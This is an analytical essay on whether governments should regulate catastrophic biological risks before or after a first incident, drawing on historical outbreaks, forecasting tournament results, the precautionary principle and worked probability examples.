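# Governing catastrophic biological risk before or after the first incident

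## Catastrophic biological events, and governing before or after them

A catastrophic biological event is an outbreak of disease, or another harm from a living agent, that grows too large for governments and societies to contain. Governments can wait for an incident and write rules in response, which is how most law on disease and dangerous biology came about, or they can act beforehand on the risks they foresee. Acting beforehand means relying on poor information and sometimes paying for protection against things that never happen. The main argument for acting beforehand is that some events could leave nobody able to learn from them.

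### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Most outbreaks are natural: a pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease) passes from animals to people, or an old disease changes and returns. Others begin with an accident in a laboratory, factory or vaccine trial. A state, group or individual can also release a pathogen on purpose, as somebody did with the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

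Accidents are the least familiar of these, partly because the people responsible have reasons to hide them. In 1979, staff at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged exhaust filter, and the machinery ran for several hours without one. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the true number is unknown. Another mishap probably started a pandemic in 1977, when H1N1 influenza, which had disappeared in 1957, came back with genes almost identical to those of strains from 1950. A virus that had kept circulating would have picked up many mutations, so this one had presumably been in storage. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus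 Genome Sequences* (2024) attributes its return to either a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine.

Separate institutions grew up around each cause. Public health services handle natural disease, laboratory biosafety rules guard against accidents, and disarmament treaties and security measures are meant to prevent attacks. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021) points out that this division of labour has a weakness, because the origin of an outbreak is often hard and sometimes impossible to establish, as the dispute over the virus behind COVID-19 illustrates. The separation also affects what specialists think about. In the interviews behind *Four moral models of global health security* (2026), some people who worked on natural outbreaks did not mention accidents or attacks, though no interviewee denied that accidents and attacks belonged to the field.

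A contagious agent, unlike a bomb or a pollutant, reproduces. A chemical spill thins out as it spreads, and a factory's emissions stop when it closes, but stopping the source of a contagious disease may not slow its spread. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of transmission, about a million in the twentieth, and more than the world's population in the thirty-third. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people become immune or change their behaviour. Still, because cases can multiply this way, the size of a release is a poor guide to the harm it will do, and a few weeks' delay can matter a great deal. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk ended after killing dozens. Smallpox does pass between people, and when one infected traveller brought it to New York in 1947, the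 city vaccinated about 2.5 million people, although it saw only a handful of further cases (Watson 2018, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*).

Some engineered organisms would share this property without causing human disease. *Steps Towards a Precautionary Risk Governance of SPAGE Technologies Including Gene-Drives* (von Gleich, 2020) discusses genetic elements designed to spread themselves through wild populations. It quotes the US National Academies' view that assessing them is more like assessing an invasive species than an ordinary genetically engineered organism. If one proves harmful after release, it may be impossible to recall.

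### What counts as catastrophic

Until recently the worst cases had no agreed name. In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre on epidemics and biological weapons, proposed a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks. ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name* reproduces it in full. The definition covers events in which biological agents, whether they emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or are used in an attack, might cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the combined control of national governments, international bodies and the private sector. Left unchecked, such events would cause great suffering and loss of life, and sustained damage to governments, economies, international relationships, social stability or global security.

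The definition sets no death threshold, so a disease that made large numbers of people infertile could qualify. ContagionLive notes that the 2009 influenza pandemic does not qualify and that HIV/AIDS arguably does. Watson, who worked at the Johns Hopkins centre, offered a rougher shorthand of the 1918 influenza pandemic "and above".

Comparing known events helps show where that line falls. Most of the figures below come from Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023), and the one for COVID-19 comes from WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Several count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in ordinary years.

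| Event | Estimated deaths | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | Confirmed deaths |
| Anthrax leak, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 | Soviet reports; true number unknown |
| Influenza, 2009 | 100,000 to 1.9 million | Excess deaths |
| Influenza, 1957 and 1968 | 2 million each | Excess deaths |
| Influenza, 1889 | 4 million | Excess deaths |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | Excess deaths; countries reported 7.0 million |
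| HIV/AIDS, 1981–2022 | 33 million | Death records and statistical models |
| Diseases and conquest in the Americas, 1492–1600 | 48 million | Net fall in population |
| Black Death, Europe, 1346–1353 | 50 million | Tax, rent and parish records, extrapolated |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 50 to 100 million | Recorded and excess deaths, compiled |

Some of these numbers are less certain than others. For COVID-19, Our World in Data prefers The Economist's estimate of 27 million deaths by November 2023 to the lower official ones. The figure for the Americas includes deaths from war and slavery as well as disease. Absolute counts also don't show what share of a population died. The Black Death killed 50 to 60% of Europeans. The 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5% of the world's people, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), though the bottom of that range implies fewer than 20 million deaths,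 far below the total in the table. COVID-19 killed roughly 0.3%. The population of the Americas fell by about 90% in a century, from some 54 million to 5.6 million, the closest case in the historical record to a biological event from which whole societies did not recover.

An event can therefore be called catastrophic without threatening human extinction. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins centre ran an exercise called Clade X, in which former US officials had to respond to the deliberate release of a fictitious engineered virus. The scenario ended with more than 150 million dead. An audience member asked Watson whether a toll like that would bring humanity to the brink. Watson answered that the world had been resilient to pandemics of that level before, though worse ones might be possible. Worries about extinction focus more often on engineered pathogens than on natural pandemics. *Extinction of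 the human species* rates a natural pandemic as very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, because it would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them.

Palmer, Tiu and colleagues (2017) criticised parts of this definition in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. They agreed that deaths should not be the only measure, noting that a disease that disabled people for years might do more damage than one that killed them quickly. But they disputed the word "sudden", since several smaller outbreaks could add up to a disaster, as could a slow decline in a population's health. In their view, health systems failed to contain the 2009 influenza partly because vaccine delivery was poor. That pandemic was mild enough for the failure to be survivable. With a worse virus, the same weakness could turn a manageable outbreak into a catastrophic one, so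 whether an event belongs in the category depends partly on what governments did before it began.

*Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 44 specialists from 11 countries, who did not readily share a definition of catastrophic biological risk. Most thought first of the 1918 influenza and the Black Death, while those who followed biotechnology worried more about engineered pathogens. Some found the term awkward and potentially divisive because it usually leaves out the infectious diseases that poorer countries face every day.

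### Acting after the incident, or before it

Reactive governance consists of rules and spending that governments adopt after an incident, shaped by what happened. For example, a town might install traffic lights at a junction after a fatal crash. Anticipatory governance consists of rules, spending and institutions adopted before any incident, based on foresight. It takes two forms. Pre-emptive controls restrict a dangerous activity before it has hurt anyone, as a ban on smoking near petrol pumps does. Preparedness is capacity built in advance to keep any incident small, such as a fire extinguisher at a petrol station.

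Pre-emptive control and preparedness suit different dangers. Pre-emptive control works mainly against accidents and misuse, because a government can refuse a licence for a risky experiment but cannot regulate a virus circulating in bats. Restrictions on the wildlife trade, which target natural outbreaks, are an exception. Preparedness, such as hospital beds and vaccine plants, is useful whatever started the outbreak, but it does not stop outbreaks from starting, and it costs money even in years without one.

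Governing after an incident has advantages, because officials know what failed and have the public's attention. Schoch-Spana and colleagues found that health experts had struggled to convince policymakers of the danger of bioterrorism until the anthrax letters arrived. But one incident may be a poor guide to the next. Palmer and colleagues warned that fear could drive governments to reorganise around lesser risks, leaving larger vulnerabilities in place for generations.

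Governments seldom act before the first incident. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, blame short election cycles, departments absorbed in daily business, and the lack of anyone accountable for dangers that cut across several ministries. Standard economic tools make things worse by giving little weight to the distant future. Their main example is New Zealand, which before COVID-19 had planned for an influenza pandemic but not for a coronavirus, although experts had been calling coronaviruses a "time bomb" since the SARS outbreak. The example is fair, but the gap in planning is easier to see in hindsight. Experts issue many warnings, and knowing which ones came true does little to show how a minister should have ranked them all beforehand.

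### The Collingridge dilemma

This difficulty has long been known in the study of technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of it in 1980, writing that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, governments could have steered the car's development in almost any direction, but hardly anyone could have described smog or the suburbs. By 1960 everyone could, but cities had been built around the car for decades. The obstacles by then are political as well as technical, because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

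Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though people often cite it as grounds for despair. Genus and Stirling (2018) recover these remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The central one is to prefer corrigible decisions, meaning those whose mistakes people can discover and correct. For instance, a society can keep several technical options open, or rely on many small installations instead of a few enormous ones. It can also learn from earlier decisions of a similar kind, even when it knows little about the technology in question.

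Keeping decisions reversible is good advice for much of biology. A regulator, for example, can license a laboratory for two years and then decline to renew. The advice works less well for an organism that spreads by itself. In Collingridge's dilemma, late control is expensive and slow but still possible. Once a contagious agent is loose, control may be impossible, and the last reversible decision is then whether to make or handle the agent at all.

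The political scientist David Guston took a different approach to the early half of the dilemma, the lack of knowledge. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes anticipatory governance as "a capacity extended throughout society that can act on a variety of inputs" to manage new technologies while that is still possible. Guston insisted that anticipating is not predicting. The word comes from Latin roots for "beforehand" and "take into possession", and is related to "capacity". To use a comparison that is not Guston's, training better prepares a boxer to meet punches he can't predict.

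Guston's version of the capacity has three main parts. Foresight means working through several plausible futures instead of relying on one. Engagement brings in members of the public, and integration puts social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers. Guston wanted the three to operate together, because the public needs scenarios to discuss and the researchers need to hear the results. The aim was to open up the options between simply going ahead with a technology and banning it, such as licences, liability rules, treaties, standards and codes of conduct.

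Guston's centre at Arizona State University tried this approach on nanotechnology, with $6.2 million from the US National Science Foundation for 2005 to 2010. In one case, a workshop on future scenarios led researchers who were developing an early diagnostic device to change the focus of their work. The result is encouraging but modest, because the evidence is the centre's own account and the researchers had agreed to take part, which someone intending harm would be unlikely to do. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston granted that the approach might not be a complete solution. Boyd and Wilson apply the term to catastrophic risks, with less emphasis on public deliberation and more on a standing body that looks for emerging risks. In that wider sense, a ban can also be anticipatory if foresight prompts it.

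### The precautionary principle

A government that foresees a risk must still decide how much evidence it needs before it restricts something. The precautionary principle is the usual answer, and it comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 conference on environment and development. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not oblige anyone to act, and it leaves room for weighing costs. The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so people who want to carry out an activity that might cause serious harm must first show that it is safe.

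The strong form is attractive where a mistake would be irreversible. But nobody can prove a negative of that kind, so if regulators applied the strong form literally, they would stop a great deal of research, including research on vaccines. Blocking a vaccine to avoid one danger would leave people exposed to the disease it was meant to prevent. The weak form avoids this problem, but it gives little guidance because it is compatible with almost any policy short of demanding complete certainty.

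European practice falls somewhere between the two. Von Gleich lists four conditions for precautionary measures that have emerged from the debate there. Knowledge must be lacking, and there must be comprehensible reasons for concern, such as signs that the effects would be irreversible or far-reaching. Someone must make at least a rudimentary comparison of costs and benefits, including the expected cost of doing nothing. Proportionate measures, which can range from labelling to a moratorium, must be available. For a biological event with no precedent, the comparison of costs and benefits is the weak point because its probabilities are largely guesses.

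Von Gleich describes a second strategy that requires less knowledge of the threat. Besides restricting a hazardous technology, a society can strengthen the systems the technology might damage so that they can cope with unforeseen events. In public health this means preparedness, which governments can work on without first determining whether any particular experiment is safe.

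## The argument that there may be no second chance

Societies have made most dangerous things safer by trial and error. After boilers exploded and ferries sank, engineers changed the designs and legislators changed the law. This works only if someone survives the error and is still able to make the changes, and after the very worst biological events there might be no one who can.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. People eventually repair the damage from an endurable disaster, however horrible, or find ways to live with it, while a terminal disaster destroys its victims or cripples them permanently. Bostrom used the term existential risk for disasters that are terminal for humanity, and argued that nobody can manage these by waiting to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from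 experience". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he added that precautions against them must be good enough on the first attempt, and conceded that few institutions can consistently achieve this.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) bases the case for precaution on the inability to learn from experience. Defenders of precaution tend to appeal to uncertainty instead, arguing that regulators should hold a thing back because nobody knows whether it is safe. But uncertainty about the long-term effects of a new sweetener, for example, is a weak reason to ban it, because a regulator can license it, watch for illness and withdraw it. If scientists knew that an experiment had exactly a one in a thousand chance of destroying a society, running it to see what happened would be a terrible idea even though the odds were certain.

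Applied to biology, the argument has five premises.

1. A biological event from which a society cannot recover is possible.
2. The probability of such an event is not negligible.
3. Reactive governance works only if people survive who can learn from the event and act on what they learn.
4. Governments cannot rely on smaller events to warn them first.
5. Measures taken in advance would reduce the risk at a tolerable cost.

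If all five premises are true, governments should take some measures against such an event before one happens. The argument leaves open which measures, and it is compatible with reacting to incidents as usual in all other cases.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on recovery. Suppose a society faces a hazard that can strike at most once a year, with a 10% chance in each of the next 50 years, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Every strike does the same harm, and the society recovers each time. Without controls, it should expect five strikes.

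A reactive government waits for the first event and then adopts controls that cut the risk from 10% a year to 1%. Over 50 years, the first event has a 99.5% chance of occurring, and on average it arrives after about ten years. The remaining 40 years or so at 1% add 0.4 expected events, for a total of about 1.4. An anticipatory government acts from the first year, but it knows less about the hazard, so its controls are cruder and only halve the risk to 5%. That gives 2.5 expected events over the 50 years. The reactive government does better here, and the advance controls would have to cut the risk by about 72% to match it.

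Now suppose the hazard is unrecoverable and has a 1% chance of striking each year. The chance of getting through all 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the chance of disaster is 39.5%. The reactive policy does not reduce that chance, however effective its controls are, because they start only after the event. Controls that halve the annual risk to 0.5% from the start reduce the chance of disaster to 22.2%.

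The example favours advance action because it assumes that the controls work, cost nothing and stay in force for half a century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) criticises people who calculate with the risk accumulated over a long time instead of the risk in each period. His criticism applies here because, if the controls lapse after ten years, the chance of disaster over the full 50 is 36.4%, which is not much better than doing nothing. The 1% annual chance is also far higher than most people who have studied the question would accept.

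### Extinction, collapse and recoverable loss

People who make the argument often mention extinction and collapse together. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, warns that engineered pandemics could kill more than half the world's population, and might end humanity or do so much damage that civilisation never recovers. The evidence for each outcome is different, so it helps to consider them separately.

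Extinction is the clearest case of an unrecoverable event and the hardest to bring about. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disease that killed 99.99% of them would still leave some 820,000. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone and concluded that it could do so only with extreme difficulty. The team considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist behind the study, described pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns" in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The study gives the argument some support because it found disease the most plausible of the routes it examined, but the team still thought extinction was very hard to cause.

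A collapse would leave no second chance if it were permanent, even if some people survived. Bostrom pointed out that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one must explain why they would fail. Past epidemics provide little basis for such an explanation. Europe lost a large part of its population to the Black Death and recovered. Many societies in the Americas did not recover after 1492, but they faced conquest and slavery as well as disease, and a worldwide pandemic would leave no healthy outside power to conquer the survivors. A more promising explanation is an agent that persisted in soil, water or animals and kept killing people, so that each attempt at rebuilding met the same disease. The clearest candidate is mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of known life.

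Other losses are enormous but recoverable. Every pandemic of the past century caused losses of this kind, and many far worse pandemics would too.

Thorstad is the most detailed critic of high estimates of biological risk. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the figures in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. On natural pandemics, Thorstad cites points that Ord himself accepts: societies survived the great plagues, and humans and similar species have lasted too long for extinction from natural causes to be likely. Thorstad adds that disease is confirmed to have wiped out only one mammal species, a rat on remote Christmas Island.

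Thorstad objects that Ord lists frightening facts about engineered pandemics without connecting them to his estimate of the risk. Laboratory escapes do happen, but a thousand-page risk assessment of dangerous pathogen research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists but, according to one expert, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also rejects Ord's claim that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon, was trying to destroy humanity.

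Thorstad remarks that nobody thinks 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, in a comment below Thorstad's essay, replied that COVID-19 is the wrong pandemic to rerun, because it killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected and the worry is about a much more virulent one. The failures of past weapons programmes are also weaker evidence about future ones if the tools keep improving. Still, Thorstad is right that Ord hasn't shown where his 1 in 30 estimate comes from. The premise that an unrecoverable event is possible still stands, because it requires only that there be no good reason to rule one out, and neither RAND nor Thorstad gives such a reason. But a bare possibility is a weak basis for policy, so the argument depends heavily on how probable such an event is.

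### What forecasters expect

The most systematic attempt to put numbers on these outcomes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. Its organisers report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that it brought together 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Bridget Williams reports the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

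| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

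The groups nearly agree about natural catastrophes but differ a hundredfold about extinction from an engineered pathogen, the estimate that matters most to the argument. Trusting the experts doesn't settle the disagreement, because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so those seven were probably more worried than their colleagues, and many of the original 14 were graduate students.

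The tournament's organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the debates in which forecasters tried to persuade each other, because written arguments might have spread dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered these questions privately, before and after the debates, without the discussion that might have narrowed the gap. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters cut their estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen about tenfold, while the experts slightly raised theirs.

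Even for natural disease, which has some historical record, the forecasters disagreed about which history to use. Teams most often put the past rate of outbreaks killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3 to 0.35% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of such an outbreak by 2100 would be 20 to 24%. Most forecasters gave much lower estimates, usually citing better medicine.

A follow-up three years later did not settle who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. It also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record gives little reason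 to prefer anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Other published estimates vary just as widely. Those that Williams collects range from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%, though they cover slightly different outcomes and dates. The 46 specialists surveyed in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) estimated the risk of a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median baseline was 0.3% a year, which comes to about 14% over 50 years.

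Bostrom argues that very low estimates shouldn't be taken at face value, because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the study has a crucial flaw, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster given the flaw, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, ten times the study's figure. But the same reasoning would raise the probability of almost any disaster that somebody has called very unlikely, and governments can't act on them all. In 2010 slides for the OECD, the association of mostly rich democracies, Wiener wrote that the lower the probability officials are willing to consider, the more scenarios they have to deal with.

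The experts' estimate of 1% by 2100 comes to about 0.013% a year, some 80 times lower than the 1% a year assumed in the worked example. Over 50 years, the chance of extinction is 0.64%, which advance controls that halved the risk would cut to 0.32%. On the superforecasters' estimate, the same controls would cut the chance from 0.0064% to 0.0032%. Whether a risk of that size is negligible depends on how much it would cost to reduce.

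### Learning while the disaster is under way

The claim that people cannot learn from an unrecoverable event in time assumes that the event is over before they can respond. That is roughly true of an asteroid strike, but a pandemic lasts for months or years, and people learn a great deal during it. Thorstad cites an estimate that distancing and similar measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, within weeks of the outbreak's discovery. Vaccines followed while the pandemic was still spreading.

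This objection is serious because it means that governments have a chance to correct their mistakes even during the first event of its kind. That chance depends on how fast the disease spreads and what resources they have. A country that has laboratories, trained staff and spare factory capacity when an outbreak begins can apply early lessons, but one that has to build them first may not have time. Learning during a pandemic therefore works best for governments that acted in advance by building this capacity.

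If an epidemic destroyed one country beyond recovery but its neighbours shut their borders in time, other countries could still learn from it and write new rules. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) therefore confines the argument that there may be no second chance to risks that might end all life or civilisation. For regional and local catastrophes, it recommends a mixture of prevention and learning from experience. Survivors of a global catastrophe might be unable to do much with what they had learned if they could no longer run a power grid or make an antibiotic.

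### Whether smaller events give warning

Small accidents are usually more common than large ones, so a society might expect to see several minor versions of a disaster before the fatal one. A warning shot is a smaller, survivable incident that reveals a larger danger in time to act. If governments could count on warning shots, much of the case for acting in advance would disappear. In the worked example, an unrecoverable event has a 1% chance of happening each year. If a related, survivable incident has a 10% chance each year, and the government cuts the risk of the unrecoverable event by nine tenths after the first such incident, the chance of disaster over 50 years is 12.8%, compared with 22.2% if the government instead halves the risk from the start. Halving the risk from the start would give the lower chance of disaster only if warning shots came less often than about once every 28 years.

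The 10% figure is plausible. Williams reports that tournament forecasters expected 0.5 to 0.67 laboratory escapes and 2 to 3.5 biological attacks by 2050, each killing at least 1,000 people. That is roughly one incident every seven to ten years. At that rate, a warning would probably come before an unrecoverable event, but the assumption that governments would respond by removing nine tenths of the larger risk is doubtful. If they only halved it, the chance of disaster would be 25.9%, and acting in advance would again be the better choice.

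There are several reasons to expect a poor response to a first incident. Governments may hide it, as the Soviet authorities did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The incident may also differ too much from later threats to be instructive, as an anthrax leak is a poor guide to what a contagious organism would do. People can also react strongly and still learn the wrong thing. *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (Wiener, 2017) cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how vivid crises can push governments into unwise rules when nobody stops to study what happened.

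Wiener wants regulators to learn from near misses, meaning incidents that almost became disasters. But without more evidence, people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. If a laboratory worker catches a dangerous virus and infects nobody else, one official may conclude that the safeguards nearly failed, and another that they held.

#### Survivorship bias

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that a long history without a catastrophe is biased evidence about how rare the largest catastrophes are, because people can look back only on histories that somebody survived. They called this effect an anthropic shadow. Suppose a certain catastrophe had a probability P of happening in some past period, and that if it happened, humanity had a probability Q of surviving. Among all the histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe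 took place is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is about 9%. Most survivors would look back on a past without the catastrophe, and if they used that share to estimate the risk, they would put it at less than a fifth of its real size. As Q approaches zero, their past provides no evidence about the risk.

This bias affects only events that would probably have killed everyone. Many people survived the Black Death and could record it, so there is no reason to think that pandemics of that size are missing from the record. The bias also doesn't affect the evidence from other mammals, because humans would be here to notice if disease had often wiped out other species. Bostrom says only that the effect weakens "to some extent" the reassurance we can take from humanity's long survival. Engineered organisms don't have a long history that could be biased.

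#### Uneventful trials

People also draw conclusions from activities that have gone well so far. The economist Fikri Pitsuwan (2022) models this in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*. Each generation, while young, decides whether to use a new technology without knowing whether it is safe or dangerous. Only the generation that uses it benefits. If the technology is dangerous, each use has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone alive, including the old. Each use without a catastrophe makes the next generation more confident that the technology is safe, until a catastrophe reveals that it is dangerous and ends the experiment.

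Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, each use has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. After ten uneventful uses they should put the chance that it is dangerous at 26%, and after twenty at 11%. Lowering their estimate is reasonable, because uneventful uses are evidence of safety. But a dangerous technology would get through ten uses without a catastrophe about 35% of the time, and the eleventh use would still have a one in ten chance of causing one.

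Pitsuwan finds that such a society can be too timid as well as too bold. A generation may go ahead because it expects its children to use the technology anyway and would rather have some of the benefit first. Or it may hold back because its own success would encourage its children to take the risk later, when the older generation has nothing to gain. Too much caution does harm in this model, because each trial produces knowledge that all later generations can use.

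Pitsuwan also works out what an ideal planner would do, which depends on whether the damage is permanent. If it is temporary, a planner who cares almost as much about future generations as about the present one should allow the technology even if it is very likely to be dangerous, because the knowledge is worth so much to later generations. If the damage is permanent, the same planner should allow the technology only when the probability that it is dangerous is below s / (s + 2), where s is the benefit to one generation divided by the harm the catastrophe does in one period. If the benefit is one twentieth of the harm, the limit is 2.4%. This is Wiener's argument in mathematical form, since the planner is equally uncertain in both cases but more cautious when the damage is permanent.

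The model doesn't include small accidents, so it can't show how often warnings would come. It does show one way warnings could be missing just as people become more willing to take the risk.

### The price of acting early

The classic case against acting in advance comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He used the term "trial without error" for the rule that nobody should try anything until they have shown it to be harmless. He argued that this rule makes people less safe, because they learn what is dangerous and what protects them mostly by trial and error. Officials who want to prevent a disaster also have to guess which one is coming, and when they guess wrong, they have spent money and attention that could have gone to something else. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks of any kind, which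 societies build through wealth, knowledge and practice with small failures.

Wildavsky's argument depends on errors being small enough to survive, so it is weak when applied to an event that would be unrecoverable. It is more useful for choosing between measures. If officials are bad at predicting threats, they should be wary of controls aimed at one imagined threat and more willing to pay for measures that help against many. Stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can switch between vaccines are resilience in Wildavsky's sense, and a government has to build them before an incident. The argument therefore supports preparedness over pre-emptive control, but it does not support waiting for a first incident.

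Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar, objects that precaution creates risks of its own, as blocking a vaccine would. He also gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the United States and Britain followed a kind of precautionary reasoning. If every option carries some risk of serious harm, a rule against taking such risks forbids all of them, including doing nothing. This is a powerful objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein treats catastrophic risks as a special case and has proposed several narrower principles for them. Wiener cites him for the view that when harm may be irreversible, it can make sense to act first and study afterwards.

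Wiener takes the objection further, arguing that a measure against one catastrophe might make another more likely, a problem he calls a catastrophe–catastrophe trade-off. A ban on research with dangerous viruses, for example, might prevent an accident but also delay the vaccine that would have ended a natural pandemic. If both outcomes are unrecoverable, nobody could learn from either, so choosing between them requires comparing their probabilities. Bostrom shares some of this worry, warning that institutions that try to act on speculative dangers may use them to excuse aggression, build oppressive security bureaucracies or restrict civil liberties, and could increase the total risk.

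Wiener proposes looking for measures that reduce several risks together. Car airbags, for example, were saving adults but killing children. Regulators protected both by moving children to the back seat and requiring airbags that adjust to the person in front of them. Such solutions aren't always available. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that eliminating a source of catastrophe, for instance by banning deepwater drilling, will often be undesirable even where a government could do it.

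By a rough calculation, whether a prevention programme is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the risk as well as on how large the risk is. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year for 50 years and halves the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. Counting only a population the size of today's, it would prevent about 26 million deaths on average on the experts' estimate of that risk, at about $1,900 each. On the superforecasters' estimate, it would prevent about 260,000, at $190,000 each. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars per life saved, so the programme looks worthwhile on both estimates, although they differ a hundredfold. If it reduced the risk by only a hundredth, the cost per life would rise to $95,000 on the experts' estimate and about $9.5 million on the superforecasters', and the second figure is at or above what regulators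 usually accept.

The effectiveness of a preventive measure matters as much as the size of the risk, and it is harder to check, because a successful programme and an unnecessary one both end with nothing happening. Governments may also pay for action against a threat that never arrives, as the United States did with its swine flu vaccinations in 1976. The claim that advance measures reduce the risk at a tolerable cost therefore has to be argued separately for each measure.

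### Recoverable but intolerable

A sceptic might doubt that any biological event would be unrecoverable and grant only that some would be intolerable. If a pandemic killed 800 million people, for example, the survivors would rebuild and write better rules. Reactive governance may then seem good enough.

Whether it is better to act before or after the first event depends on how often such events happen. In the worked example, the reactive government did better against a survivable hazard because the hazard struck about once a decade, so the lesson from the first event could reduce risk for some 40 years. If a survivable hazard instead has a 1% chance of striking each year, a society with no controls should expect 0.5 events in 50 years. Controls adopted after the first event reduce this only to 0.41, because in most cases the event never comes or comes too late for the lesson to be of much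 use. When disasters are this rare, most of the expected harm comes from the first one. Controls that halve the risk from the start reduce the expected number to 0.25. With these assumptions, acting in advance is better whenever the hazard strikes less than about once in 26 years, even though the society recovers every time.

The weaker claim also avoids most of the dispute over probabilities. Superforecasters' and biorisk experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed a hundredfold, but their estimates of the chance that a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity were close. Adding the median estimates for natural and engineered pathogens puts the chance of the latter by 2100 at roughly 2% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. Even the lower figure implies about 15 million expected deaths. Someone who finds Ord's estimate absurd can accept that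 figure and still think governments spend too little.

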